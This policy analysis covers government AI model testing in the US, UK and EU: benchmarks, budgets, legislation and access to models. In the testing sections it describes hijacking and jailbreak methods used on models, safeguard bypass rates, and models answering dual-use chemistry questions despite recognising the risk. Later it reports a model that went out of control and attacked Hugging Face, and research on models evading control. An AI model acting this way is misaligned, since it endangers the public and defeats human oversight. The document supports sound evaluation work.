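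Writing good private tests takes subject experts as well as AI experts. PortBench needs software engineers, and the cyber tests need security specialists. Chemistry and biology are harder for a small office to staff because the institute needs scientists who understand weapons as well as ordinary laboratory work.

### DualChem: expertise from outside

Scale AI, which builds tests of AI models for business and government, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem on 28 October 2026. It was the first benchmark to come from a February 2025 research agreement between Scale and the institute. Scale asked which national security subject to start with, and the institute chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale knew how to build high-quality tests, while the government understood the risks and could bring the right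 people together.

DualChem has 600 questions, which experts selected and evaluators with doctorates reviewed. Its questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could make a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas older tests mostly asked for something plainly harmful. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. The models were right about half the time, and the best model about 67% of the time. They often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they did not find this pattern.

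Under the type of agreement that the institute and Scale signed, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but cannot pay its partner. That is a bargain for an office with the institute's budget. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could "build this over and over again" in other subjects. But the institute depends on what a company is willing to do unpaid, and Scale has a commercial interest in governments deciding they need more tests. The institute also needs enough chemists of its own to tell whether the questions are any good. Fenkell agreed that the analysis and the policy decisions have to stay with the government.

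### Getting a model's best performance

Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, a step they call elicitation. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse on mathematics without a set of instructions that its developer supplied. For longer tasks, the institute runs each model in the same basic agent software with a limit of up to a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens that the model only reads count for less. Equal limits make the comparison fair, but they don't show what an attacker with more money could get out of the same model. In the joint study of Kimi K3, the limit for the network attack was 100 million tokens.

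The institute acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and budget. Its own results also vary, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21.4% on ExploitBench in the July report and 24% in the joint study two weeks later. The gap doesn't change any conclusion about GLM-5.2, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences between models.

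In security tests, the institute looks for the attack most likely to succeed. It tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used a separate set of practice cases to pick the most effective one for each model and situation, as a real attacker might. It also has an automated system that keeps generating new attacks tailored to a model. GLM-5.2 held out longer against that system than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. In 2025 the institute relied partly on AgentDojo, a public set of hijacking tests, and by 2026 it was using its own private set, HijackEval.

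### Comparing the scores

One model can beat another on some benchmarks and lose on others, so the institute now uses item response theory to combine the results into one score per model. Psychologists developed the method for exams in which students answer different questions of varying difficulty. The institute gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This probability is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 1 as ability rises further above difficulty. The institute then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results.

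The institute reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In the V4 Pro evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has an estimated chance of about 93%. The institute plots these scores against release dates to estimate the lag in months.

A figure such as "eight months behind" leaves a lot out. The method assumes that every task measures the same underlying ability, so a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking gets a score in between. The institute therefore calculates cyber ability separately. Kimi K3's cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, and NIST warned that it was less certain than the others. The lag also depends on which American models are included. The V4 Pro chart included only publicly released ones, so a company's unreleased models could be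 further ahead than the chart shows.

Cost comparisons need a similar choice. The rule the institute published in 2026 excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The rule is reasonable, but the whole cost finding depends on that one model.

### Deciding what to publish

The report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July and was published on 17 July. It quotes Z.ai's market value as of the 17th, so someone edited it after the 8th, though it does not list its reviewers. Reviewing a cyber test report before publication requires staff who can judge which details would help an attacker. Staff with security clearances can also judge whether the results involve classified information.

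The institute's reports stopped including censorship findings in 2026. The V4 Pro evaluation of 1 May had none, and neither did the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The June pause in publishing cannot be why the findings were originally left out, because the White House reportedly ordered it five weeks after the V4 Pro evaluation.

The reports on Chinese models also include some results for American ones. In the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview scores 57.2% on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score. The public depends on developers for more detailed findings. CyberScoop reported, for example, that OpenAI chose to disclose that NIST's testing had helped it learn about two new vulnerabilities. Companies are more likely to publicise flaws after fixing them.

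### Objections to the DeepSeek report

Lutnick announced the report by declaring that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The software developer Eric Hartford replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or theft of data. That seems to be right, since NIST claims none of those things in its summary of the findings. NIST does say that DeepSeek's models are easy to trick, which matters much more to a company that gives one access to its email than to a student using one for mathematics. Hartford's objection is to the framing, and it is stronger against Lutnick's statement than against the measurements.

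The comparison is also open to question, because an American company's model usually comes with filters around it, while downloaded weights come with none. The institute stated in its GLM-5.2 report that it tested the American models with the safeguards the public gets, and the Chinese models as downloaded. This fairly reflects what a careless user would get, but it does not show that Chinese developers train their models worse, and a careful company could add its own filters. Such tests also don't capture the full risk of misuse, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can remove its trained-in refusals altogether. The institute therefore treats its safeguard results as a lower limit on how easy misuse is.

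The report was also out of date on DeepSeek's best model from the start, because DeepSeek released V3.2 the week the report appeared. The 2026 evaluations have come out much faster, usually within about a month of the model's release.

The institute does not appear to have replied directly to Hartford. In its later reports, it addressed some of the wider suspicion of bias by choosing the benchmarks in advance, giving error margins and explaining how it chose the model for the cost comparison. The results are stronger evidence against bias, because an office that only wanted to flatter American companies would not have reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival, or that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack.

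### What a government tester adds, and its limits

The institute's clearest advantage is its access to models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, and few outsiders could have tested it with its filters off. Neither Z.ai nor a university could easily compare it with Chinese models on the same tasks and with the same budget. It is harder for outsiders to judge how much the government's classified knowledge of threats helps, because the institute's published evaluations are unclassified and readers can't see what that knowledge changed.

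The institute also has no model to sell. When Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, simple techniques got round its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Anthropic's own protected models. The result may be accurate, but it comes from a competitor. The institute separately found that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable at cyber tasks, which makes that half of Anthropic's warning more believable. UK AISI provides a similar check on the American institute. It found GLM-5.2 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but closer to the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks.

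However, the institute's mandate to promote American AI gives it a political interest in the result. The V4 Pro cost figures suggest that this interest has not corrupted the measurements. It has more obviously affected which questions the institute asks in public, and these reports contain very little about whether new American models are safe.

Access to American models also depends on the developers' consent, and the federal scheme allows at most 30 days for testing. A week was enough for one main cyber benchmark and a simulated attack on Kimi K3, but an uplift study in a laboratory would take longer.

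The quicker tests are a poor substitute. The institute's biology test for GLM-5.2 recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. DualChem's results suggest that correctness matters, since models got about half of its chemistry questions wrong. A model that answers everything may help a would-be attacker less than its refusal rate implies, or more if the attacker can tell good answers from bad. NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), tries to settle how to measure this help properly.

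## Paying for the institute: the $28 million request and the bills to make it permanent

The institute, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, has had a budget of about $10 million a year since fiscal year 2024. In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to nearly triple that, in a budget proposal that would cut NIST's total funding by more than half. Several members of Congress want to establish the institute in law, but they disagree widely about how much it should cost and what it should do.

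### What Congress set aside for 2026

The institute has no appropriation of its own. Congress funds NIST's research as one account and explains in an accompanying statement how it wants NIST to divide the money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that the fiscal 2026 statement set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" for the institute. Because the institute's figure is a maximum, NIST could have spent less on it without ignoring Congress's instructions.

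That year's spending law cut NIST's own research programme by $13 million, even though it raised the agency's total from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. Of the new total, $663 million was for earmarks, which are projects that individual members of Congress choose, mostly outside NIST. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the increase in the total.

### The request for 2027

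*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from June, describes a plan to increase the institute's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, though both figures need some explanation.

The budget documents do not explain why they start at $11 million when Congress had allowed up to $10 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million as the enacted amount for AI, $1 million more than the minimum Congress had set, so NIST may have added $1 million from its general research money. However, the words "up to" suggest that Congress meant $10 million as a limit.

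The $28 million is probably about a million too high. The submission includes a $17 million increase for AI, but $0.947 million of that covers inflation across all of NIST's AI work, leaving $16.053 million to expand the institute. The total in the slides seems to include the whole $17 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, puts the institute's new total at $27 million, which fits the detailed figures better.

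According to the briefing paper, about $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems. Another $5 million would go to "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models", with an emphasis on free speech and American values. The administration requested this money about two months before officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing evaluations.

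The submission would also add 34 posts to the 93 that NIST has for AI. It budgets for the equivalent of only 25 extra full-time workers in the first year, presumably because hiring takes time. The funding increase comes to about $472,000 per new post, far more than a federal salary, so much of it is probably for computing, equipment and contracts.

### Why NIST's total would fall

The administration asked for $854 million for NIST as a whole, compared with the $1,847 million that Congress enacted for 2026. The White House budget office, OMB, justified the cut as an end to "wasteful spending". Two-thirds of the cut comes from leaving out one-time earmarks. If those are excluded from the 2026 figure, the cut is 28% rather than 54%. Most of the rest comes from ending a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers.

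The laboratories would still lose $115 million, or about 14%, and some of that cut could affect the institute. NIST's submission would cut biotechnology from $57 million to $38 million while keeping all 150 posts, leaving the scientists much less money for their work. The institute draws on biotechnology expertise when it designs tests for biological risks. If it grows while NIST's laboratories lose funding, it might have to hire or buy skills that it can now borrow.

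The request is a poor guide to what Congress will do. For fiscal 2026 the president asked for $707 million for NIST's laboratories, and Congress provided $844 million, according to an earlier presentation by Gates and Szakal. Congress rejected the proposed cuts, and it could also reject the proposed increase for the institute.

### The committee bills and the stopgap

The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), reported on 15 May, provides $1 billion for NIST's research account, including $275 million in earmarks. That leaves $725 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the president requested. The bill keeps the manufacturing programme that the White House wanted to end.

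The NIST section of the House bill has no line for the institute. The institute's 2026 money had no line of its own in the law either, so the omission does not mean the committee wants to give it nothing. But if the institute gets its full increase from an account of this size, NIST will have to cut its other research a little more than the president proposed.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft six months later, on 12 November. In the opening summary of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee supports AI research at NIST and two other science agencies but gives no dollar amount for the institute.

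Neither bill has become law. NIST has stopgap funding until 11 December 2026, and negotiations were still under way when the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described them. Until Congress passes a full-year law, the institute cannot count on the money for 34 new posts. If Congress extended the stopgap for the full year, the institute would have about $10 million for a fourth year in a row.

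### How far $10 million goes

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At this rate, $10 million would cover the AI use alone of about 17 researchers, and $27 million would cover 45. NIST's whole AI budget of $56 million comes to about $602,000 per post, including salary and equipment, which is about what the median OpenAI researcher uses in AI alone.

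The comparison makes the institute look poorer than it is. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and a researcher who builds models may need far more AI than one who tests them. A test can also be cheap to run. In the joint British and American study, Kimi K3 made ten attempts at a simulated attack, each limited to 100 million tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, ten attempts at the limit would cost $5,000.

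Staff are a bigger expense, because companies compete for the people who can write and run good tests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the July hearing that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the institute to attract talented people for temporary "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

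### The bills to establish the institute in law

Three House texts from 2026 would give the institute a basis in law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote a discussion draft with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Obernolte and Trahan, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). He also has a narrower bill, H.R. 9363, whose details here come from the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The third text is by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat (Lieu, *American Leadership in AI Act*, 2026).

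| | Great American AI Act | H.R. 9363 | Lieu's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | 27 duties, including model tests, voluntary standards and oversight of private auditors | Test American and foreign models, compare progress, support voluntary standards | Research how to measure AI, test models, support voluntary standards |
| Power over developers | Can order extra audits and refer breaches for prosecution | None | None |
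| Authorised money | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | $10 million for 2027 |
| State laws | Blocks those that specifically regulate model development | Does not block them | Does not block them |
| Expires after | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| Status | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Approved by House Science Committee, June 2026 | Introduced, April 2026 |

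None of the three would make the institute permanent, because each provision expires unless Congress renews it. Congress would also have to appropriate the authorised sums separately before the institute could receive them. H.R. 9363 would authorise less than the administration has requested for 2027. House rules allow members to object to spending above an authorised level, although the House often waives those rules.

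**The Great American AI Act** would turn the institute into something close to a regulator. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a private auditor to check it every six months. The institute's director would license the auditors, read their reports and revoke the licences of those that did poor work. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the director within 15 days of discovering them. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million each, with each day counted as a separate violation.

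In exchange, companies would get relief from state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still enforce general laws and enforce rules on how people use a model after its release. The audits and the block on state laws would both end after three years.

**H.R. 9363** would keep the institute's work voluntary. It would rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and expressly deny its director any power to regulate or enforce. It would also require the White House to include the director in interagency discussions of AI policy. Had that requirement been in force, the institute would have had a formal place in the discussions that led to the June 2026 executive order.

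The bill lets the Commerce Department hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. The limit is badly drafted because it applies to all staff appointed "under this subsection", including the institute's ordinary employees. Read literally, it would cap the entire staff at 15. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment because the right number was not yet clear, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

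**Lieu's bill** is the cheapest and the closest to NIST's traditional work. It would make NIST's director, or someone the director chooses, the head of the institute. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, is already the institute's acting head, so the bill could make that arrangement permanent. It also includes a useful protection that the other two bills lack, requiring NIST to provide a confidential and anonymous way for staff, outside researchers and the public to report breaches of its scientific integrity rules.

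The nearest Senate counterpart to H.R. 9363 is a bipartisan bill on AI standards that its sponsors have renewed. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* says that the bill would create a prize competition and a programme of testbeds, which are facilities for trying out AI systems, and would build on the recommendations of an AI advisory body. Both bills address standards, but the Senate bill lacks the House bill's detailed plan for the institute.

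### The case for a larger budget

Obernolte thinks the institute will eventually need close to $100 million a year, which is more than its British counterpart gets. At the July hearing, he pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face. The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of its own system, but it is weaker evidence for this budget, because nobody has shown that a better-funded institute would have caught the problem.

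The $100 million is also a rough guess. In the Great American AI Act, that sum would pay for testing as well as for licensing auditors and handling incident reports. Obernolte later proposed the same amount in an amendment to H.R. 9363, which includes neither of the last two jobs. He withdrew that amendment too, saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

Support for some increase is broad, however. The science committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously. Its Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported authorising more than $20 million but did not want the figure to endanger the bill, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for $100 million. Kratsios said at the same July hearing that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources". His support is not fully independent, because the White House had already asked for the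 increase and he reportedly helps manage the institute.

In April, ARI (2026) organised a letter to House appropriators from 26 organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and several AI safety groups. They argued that the government needs sound test methods before it can make effective AI policy, and that NIST has earned trust as an impartial standard-setter over more than a century. This is a good argument for putting the work in NIST, but it assumes that NIST can stay impartial about AI, which the White House's interventions in 2026 have made less certain.

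OpenAI's call for more funding may be partly self-interested, but a company can also want a competent federal tester because customers trust the results. The institute could do useful work whichever motive is behind the call.

### Whether private evaluators could do the job

Organisations outside government already test frontier models. METR, a non-profit research group in California, measures how well AI systems can complete long tasks on their own, and Scale AI built the chemistry benchmark DualChem. Private groups can pay more than the government and hire faster. They can also publish without asking the White House, which matters because the institute has said little about new American models.

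Private evaluators still depend on the companies for access. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR said this was not its usual practice, but a government tester would not necessarily have to accept such a condition. Private evaluators also generally lack the government's classified knowledge of threats.

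A bigger institute would duplicate some private work. Running a public benchmark on a released model adds little if another group has already done it, so the institute should leave most of that work to others. Independent repetition is more useful when the first tester has something to sell, as with Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. H.R. 9363 would require the director to avoid unnecessary duplication, but only of NIST's other AI work.

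The Great American AI Act tries to combine the two approaches, with private auditors inspecting developers and the institute inspecting the auditors. Developers would pay for the audits, so the government would not need to hire all the inspectors, but it would still need its own experts. Before licensing an auditor, the director would have to find every part of the auditor's plan adequate for each type of catastrophic risk, from biological weapons to loss of control. Officials who couldn't test a model themselves would have trouble making that judgment.

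The draft also protects a licensed auditor from most lawsuits if a model it has checked causes a catastrophe. Without that protection, few firms might take on the work. But the protection also removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful, so more depends on the institute's supervision.

### Regulation and industry influence

H.R. 9363 rules out regulatory powers for the office, and Lieu's bill does much the same. Some opponents of new AI rules may worry that a well-funded testing office will drift into regulation, and they have some reason to, because Obernolte's own discussion draft from the same month would give the office many of those powers. But Congress would have to vote for that change, so the institute could not assume the powers on its own as its budget grew.

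Companies may become less open with a tester that could later punish them. All three texts try to prevent this by barring federal, state and local governments from using what a company shares with the institute to regulate that company. This should encourage companies to cooperate, but it could also leave officials knowing about a serious problem and unable to use the evidence unless they obtained it some other way.

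The opposite concern is that the industry will gain too much influence over the institute. Under H.R. 9363, the director decides whether to publish an evaluation but needs a company's consent to release information it provided. The institute's own test scores might not count as such information, but a report on an unreleased model would be hard to write without some information from the company. The company could delay or weaken the report by withholding consent.

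The Great American AI Act would let the institute charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend the income without waiting for Congress. This would protect it from stopgap funding bills and from cuts proposed by a hostile White House, but it would make the institute partly dependent on the firms it oversees. The draft limits the fees to the institute's costs and requires the director to set them by public rule, which leaves less room for private bargaining.

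The institute is open to industry influence even on a low budget. It relied on Scale to build DualChem without pay, and it needs developers' help to test most American models. With more money, the institute could build more of its own tests and hire more people who can challenge a company's account, but it would still need permission to see unreleased models.

### Whether to secure independence first

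The most serious objection to the increase is that Congress might pay for findings that the public never sees. None of the three texts gives the director a fixed term, limits the reasons for firing one, or stops White House officials from editing a draft report. H.R. 9363 allows the director to publish evaluations, but a director who could be fired at any time might hesitate to publish an unwelcome one.

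Waiting for better protection also carries risks, because experts who leave for industry are hard to replace and an institute that spends another year on $10 million will probably fall further behind the models it tests. Secret evaluations can also be useful if officials act on them or a company fixes a flaw before release. On the present evidence, the $27 million request is therefore easier to defend than $100 million a year, because it comes with a plan for specific posts and work, while the larger sum depends on duties that Congress has not yet assigned.

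Congress could also attach conditions to the increase. It often withholds part of an agency's money until the agency meets a requirement, such as delivering a report. Appropriators could release the $5 million for publishing evaluations only after the institute resumed regular public reports on American as well as Chinese models, with a classified annex for details that would help attackers. They could also require the Commerce Department to tell Congress whenever an official outside NIST asked for changes to a draft. Congress could impose either condition without passing any of the three bills.

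## Britain and the European Union: public AI expertise with more money or more legal power

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than eight times the US institute's budget but no legal right to see a model. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how far money can make up for a lack of legal authority, and legal authority for a lack of testers.

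### Britain's budget and staff

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023, the year it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. It is a directorate of the science and technology department, not a separate regulator. In 2025 both UK AISI and the American institute dropped "safety" from their names, and UK AISI replaced it with "security". But it kept a wider range of research than the US institute, which concentrates on cyberattacks and weapons. UK AISI still studies whether models could copy themselves or evade human control. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote to Parliament in 2025 that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

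UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, or about $86 million at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. That roughly matches the eight-to-one ratio ABC News reported. But this money also pays for research on making AI safer, including grants to outside scientists, so the gap in spending on tests alone is probably smaller.

The overall gap may soon widen. In October HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, announced another £120 million for UK AISI but did not say how many years it would cover (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the government spread the money over three years on top of the existing budget, UK AISI would have £106 million a year, nearly 14 times what the US institute gets now.

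UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It shares those facilities with other researchers, so the figure does not show how much computing time it gets. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Britain has therefore accepted the kind of conflict of interest that Collin Burns's appointment raised in Washington, in order to hire people who know how the companies work.

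The British institute is also close to the head of government. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, doubled as the prime minister's AI adviser. UK AISI kept publishing, so such closeness does not by itself stop a testing office from releasing its work. But its freedom to publish depends on ministers' goodwill, much as the American institute's depends on the White House.

### What the British tests found and changed

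The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Once a company builds a capable model, defenders therefore have less time to prepare before criminals can run a similar one without any safeguards.

In April 2026 UK AISI judged Anthropic's Mythos substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had tested, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). On 15 April two ministers warned companies in an open letter that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses that only rare experts could find before (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). The test probably strengthened the warning, although news of the models' abilities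 was already public and the ministers might have written anyway. The letter gave advice but placed no new duty on anyone.

UK AISI's advice again reached the top of the government in November, when De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The letter warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and called the same day for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. He wants countries to reach it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

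Changes in products are harder to trace to the British tests. UK AISI says its work with companies lets it "support their safety-related decisions", but its general description of that work gives no example of a decision that changed. Companies may prefer to keep such cases private, so the public cannot verify much of the benefit.

Information about a threat protects people only if someone acts on it. In late November, attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, seven months after the ministers' warning. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The investigation is still under way, but if Burnham is right, this was the kind of threat that UK AISI had been measuring.

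### How Britain lost access, then regained it

Developers give UK AISI early access to their models voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic did not provide its new model, Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). The decision led to fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

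The government replied that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release the previous week. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story, also quotes the government's boast that Britain has "the best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally". The boast was fair about funding but did not answer the question about access.

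Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them (relayed in Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official explained the request by saying "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

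The aim is reasonable, but the policy may not have been as uniform as the official suggested. UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, though American officials may have finished with that model first. The request was enough to stop the British tests of Mythos 5.1, even though nobody has pointed to a law that required Anthropic to comply.

The Trump administration reversed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change and was "very confident" that tests would continue. But he added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

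Britain's spending still helped by paying for skilled testers, who make UK AISI useful to developers and so give them a reason to cooperate. A less respected office might have found it harder to regain access. However, a budget several times larger would not have prevented the September request.

### Where the British AI bill stands

Burnham's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The essay *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by oliritchie, quotes the promise and argues that Burnham should now keep it. As of early December 2026, the government has not introduced a bill to do so.

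Ministers have preferred to regulate how people use AI. In a written answer in April, Narayan said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use", while UK AISI gathers evidence of the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When asked about AI legislation in July, a minister in the House of Lords pointed instead to a planned bill on regulation for growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

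Pressure for a law grew during the autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for an AI bill and a single regulator with enforcement powers. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British policy, including no legal power to get access to models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a dangerous system. Parliamentary committees can recommend a law, but the government largely decides which bills get enough time to pass.

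Burnham's plan of 30 November relies on cooperation. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent tests (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement promises a cabinet committee on AI and a law on cyber security, but does not mention an AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come first.

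A power to demand access would help most when a developer did not want to cooperate. It might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The obvious penalty for refusing would be to bar a company from selling the model in Britain, where Anthropic was not yet selling it.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. The strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they are capable and widely used enough to cause large-scale harm. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

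A company that knows it is developing one of these models must notify the Commission, and it must assess and reduce the risks. Those duties took effect in August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to:

- demand information and documents from a developer
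- get access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require the developer to reduce a risk
- restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it
- impose a fine

All these powers apply in December 2026. They cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and a company can be fined for refusing a request for information (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, many times UK AISI's annual budget.

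The AI Office plans to use its formal powers, including fines, only when talking to developers is not enough. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the office's first choice as "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and developers discuss how to assess and reduce risks. The office had already held such talks and received information before August.

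This approach makes the AI Office hard to judge from the outside. A company facing a possible fine of 3% of its turnover has a good reason to settle in private, so officials might change its behaviour without issuing a penalty. They might also accept weak promises in those talks. Counting fines would not reveal which had happened. It would be more useful to know what the companies changed afterwards and whether anyone tested the results.

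Developers' cooperation so far is modestly encouraging. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet their legal duties, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* They knew the Commission would soon be able to enforce those duties, which probably made the code more attractive.

### Why legal access still requires testers

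Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that its model refuses nearly all requests for help with a cyberattack. Officials can demand the test records, but these show only the jailbreaks that the developer tried. A skilled tester would have to design and run a better jailbreak to find out whether it works. Without one, the AI Office could use its legal power to get the records and still be misled.

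The Commission says it has set up the "structures and competencies" it needs to use its enforcement powers, but does not say how many of its staff can test a frontier model. That number matters more than the AI Office's total staff, because lawyers and policy officials cannot do the tests. The AI Office need not employ every tester, because it can commission independent evaluations with access to a model's source code. It would still need its own experts to judge the evaluators' work.

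British testers could in principle supply some of that skill. Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, and the AI Office has the legal access that UK AISI lacks. An arrangement between them would have to protect companies' secrets, and developers might object if information they were legally required to provide went to a government outside the EU. The arrangement would still be cheaper than building a second large testing team in Brussels.

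Britain also has an advantage in the timing of access. The AI Act doesn't require developers to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, and a formal request could take time. When developers cooperate, UK AISI tests models before release, when flaws are easiest to fix. A voluntary test before release may prevent more harm than a compulsory one afterwards, at least when the company is willing to act on the result.

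The AI Office probably has no power over a model that a company keeps out of Europe. If Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations indefinitely, the threat to restrict its sale in the EU would have had little effect. American export rules could conflict more sharply with the office's demands. If the Commerce Department issued another order like the one in June against Anthropic, a company might have to either break American law by giving European officials access or withdraw the model from the EU.

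### What does not carry over to the United States

The US government doesn't need to persuade another country to let it see the leading models, because the largest developers are American companies. It also has a good deal of influence over those companies without a law like the EU's. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The request to hold models back from UK AISI is further evidence of that influence, because it let the US government decide when the British institute could start work, even though that institute was larger than its American counterpart.

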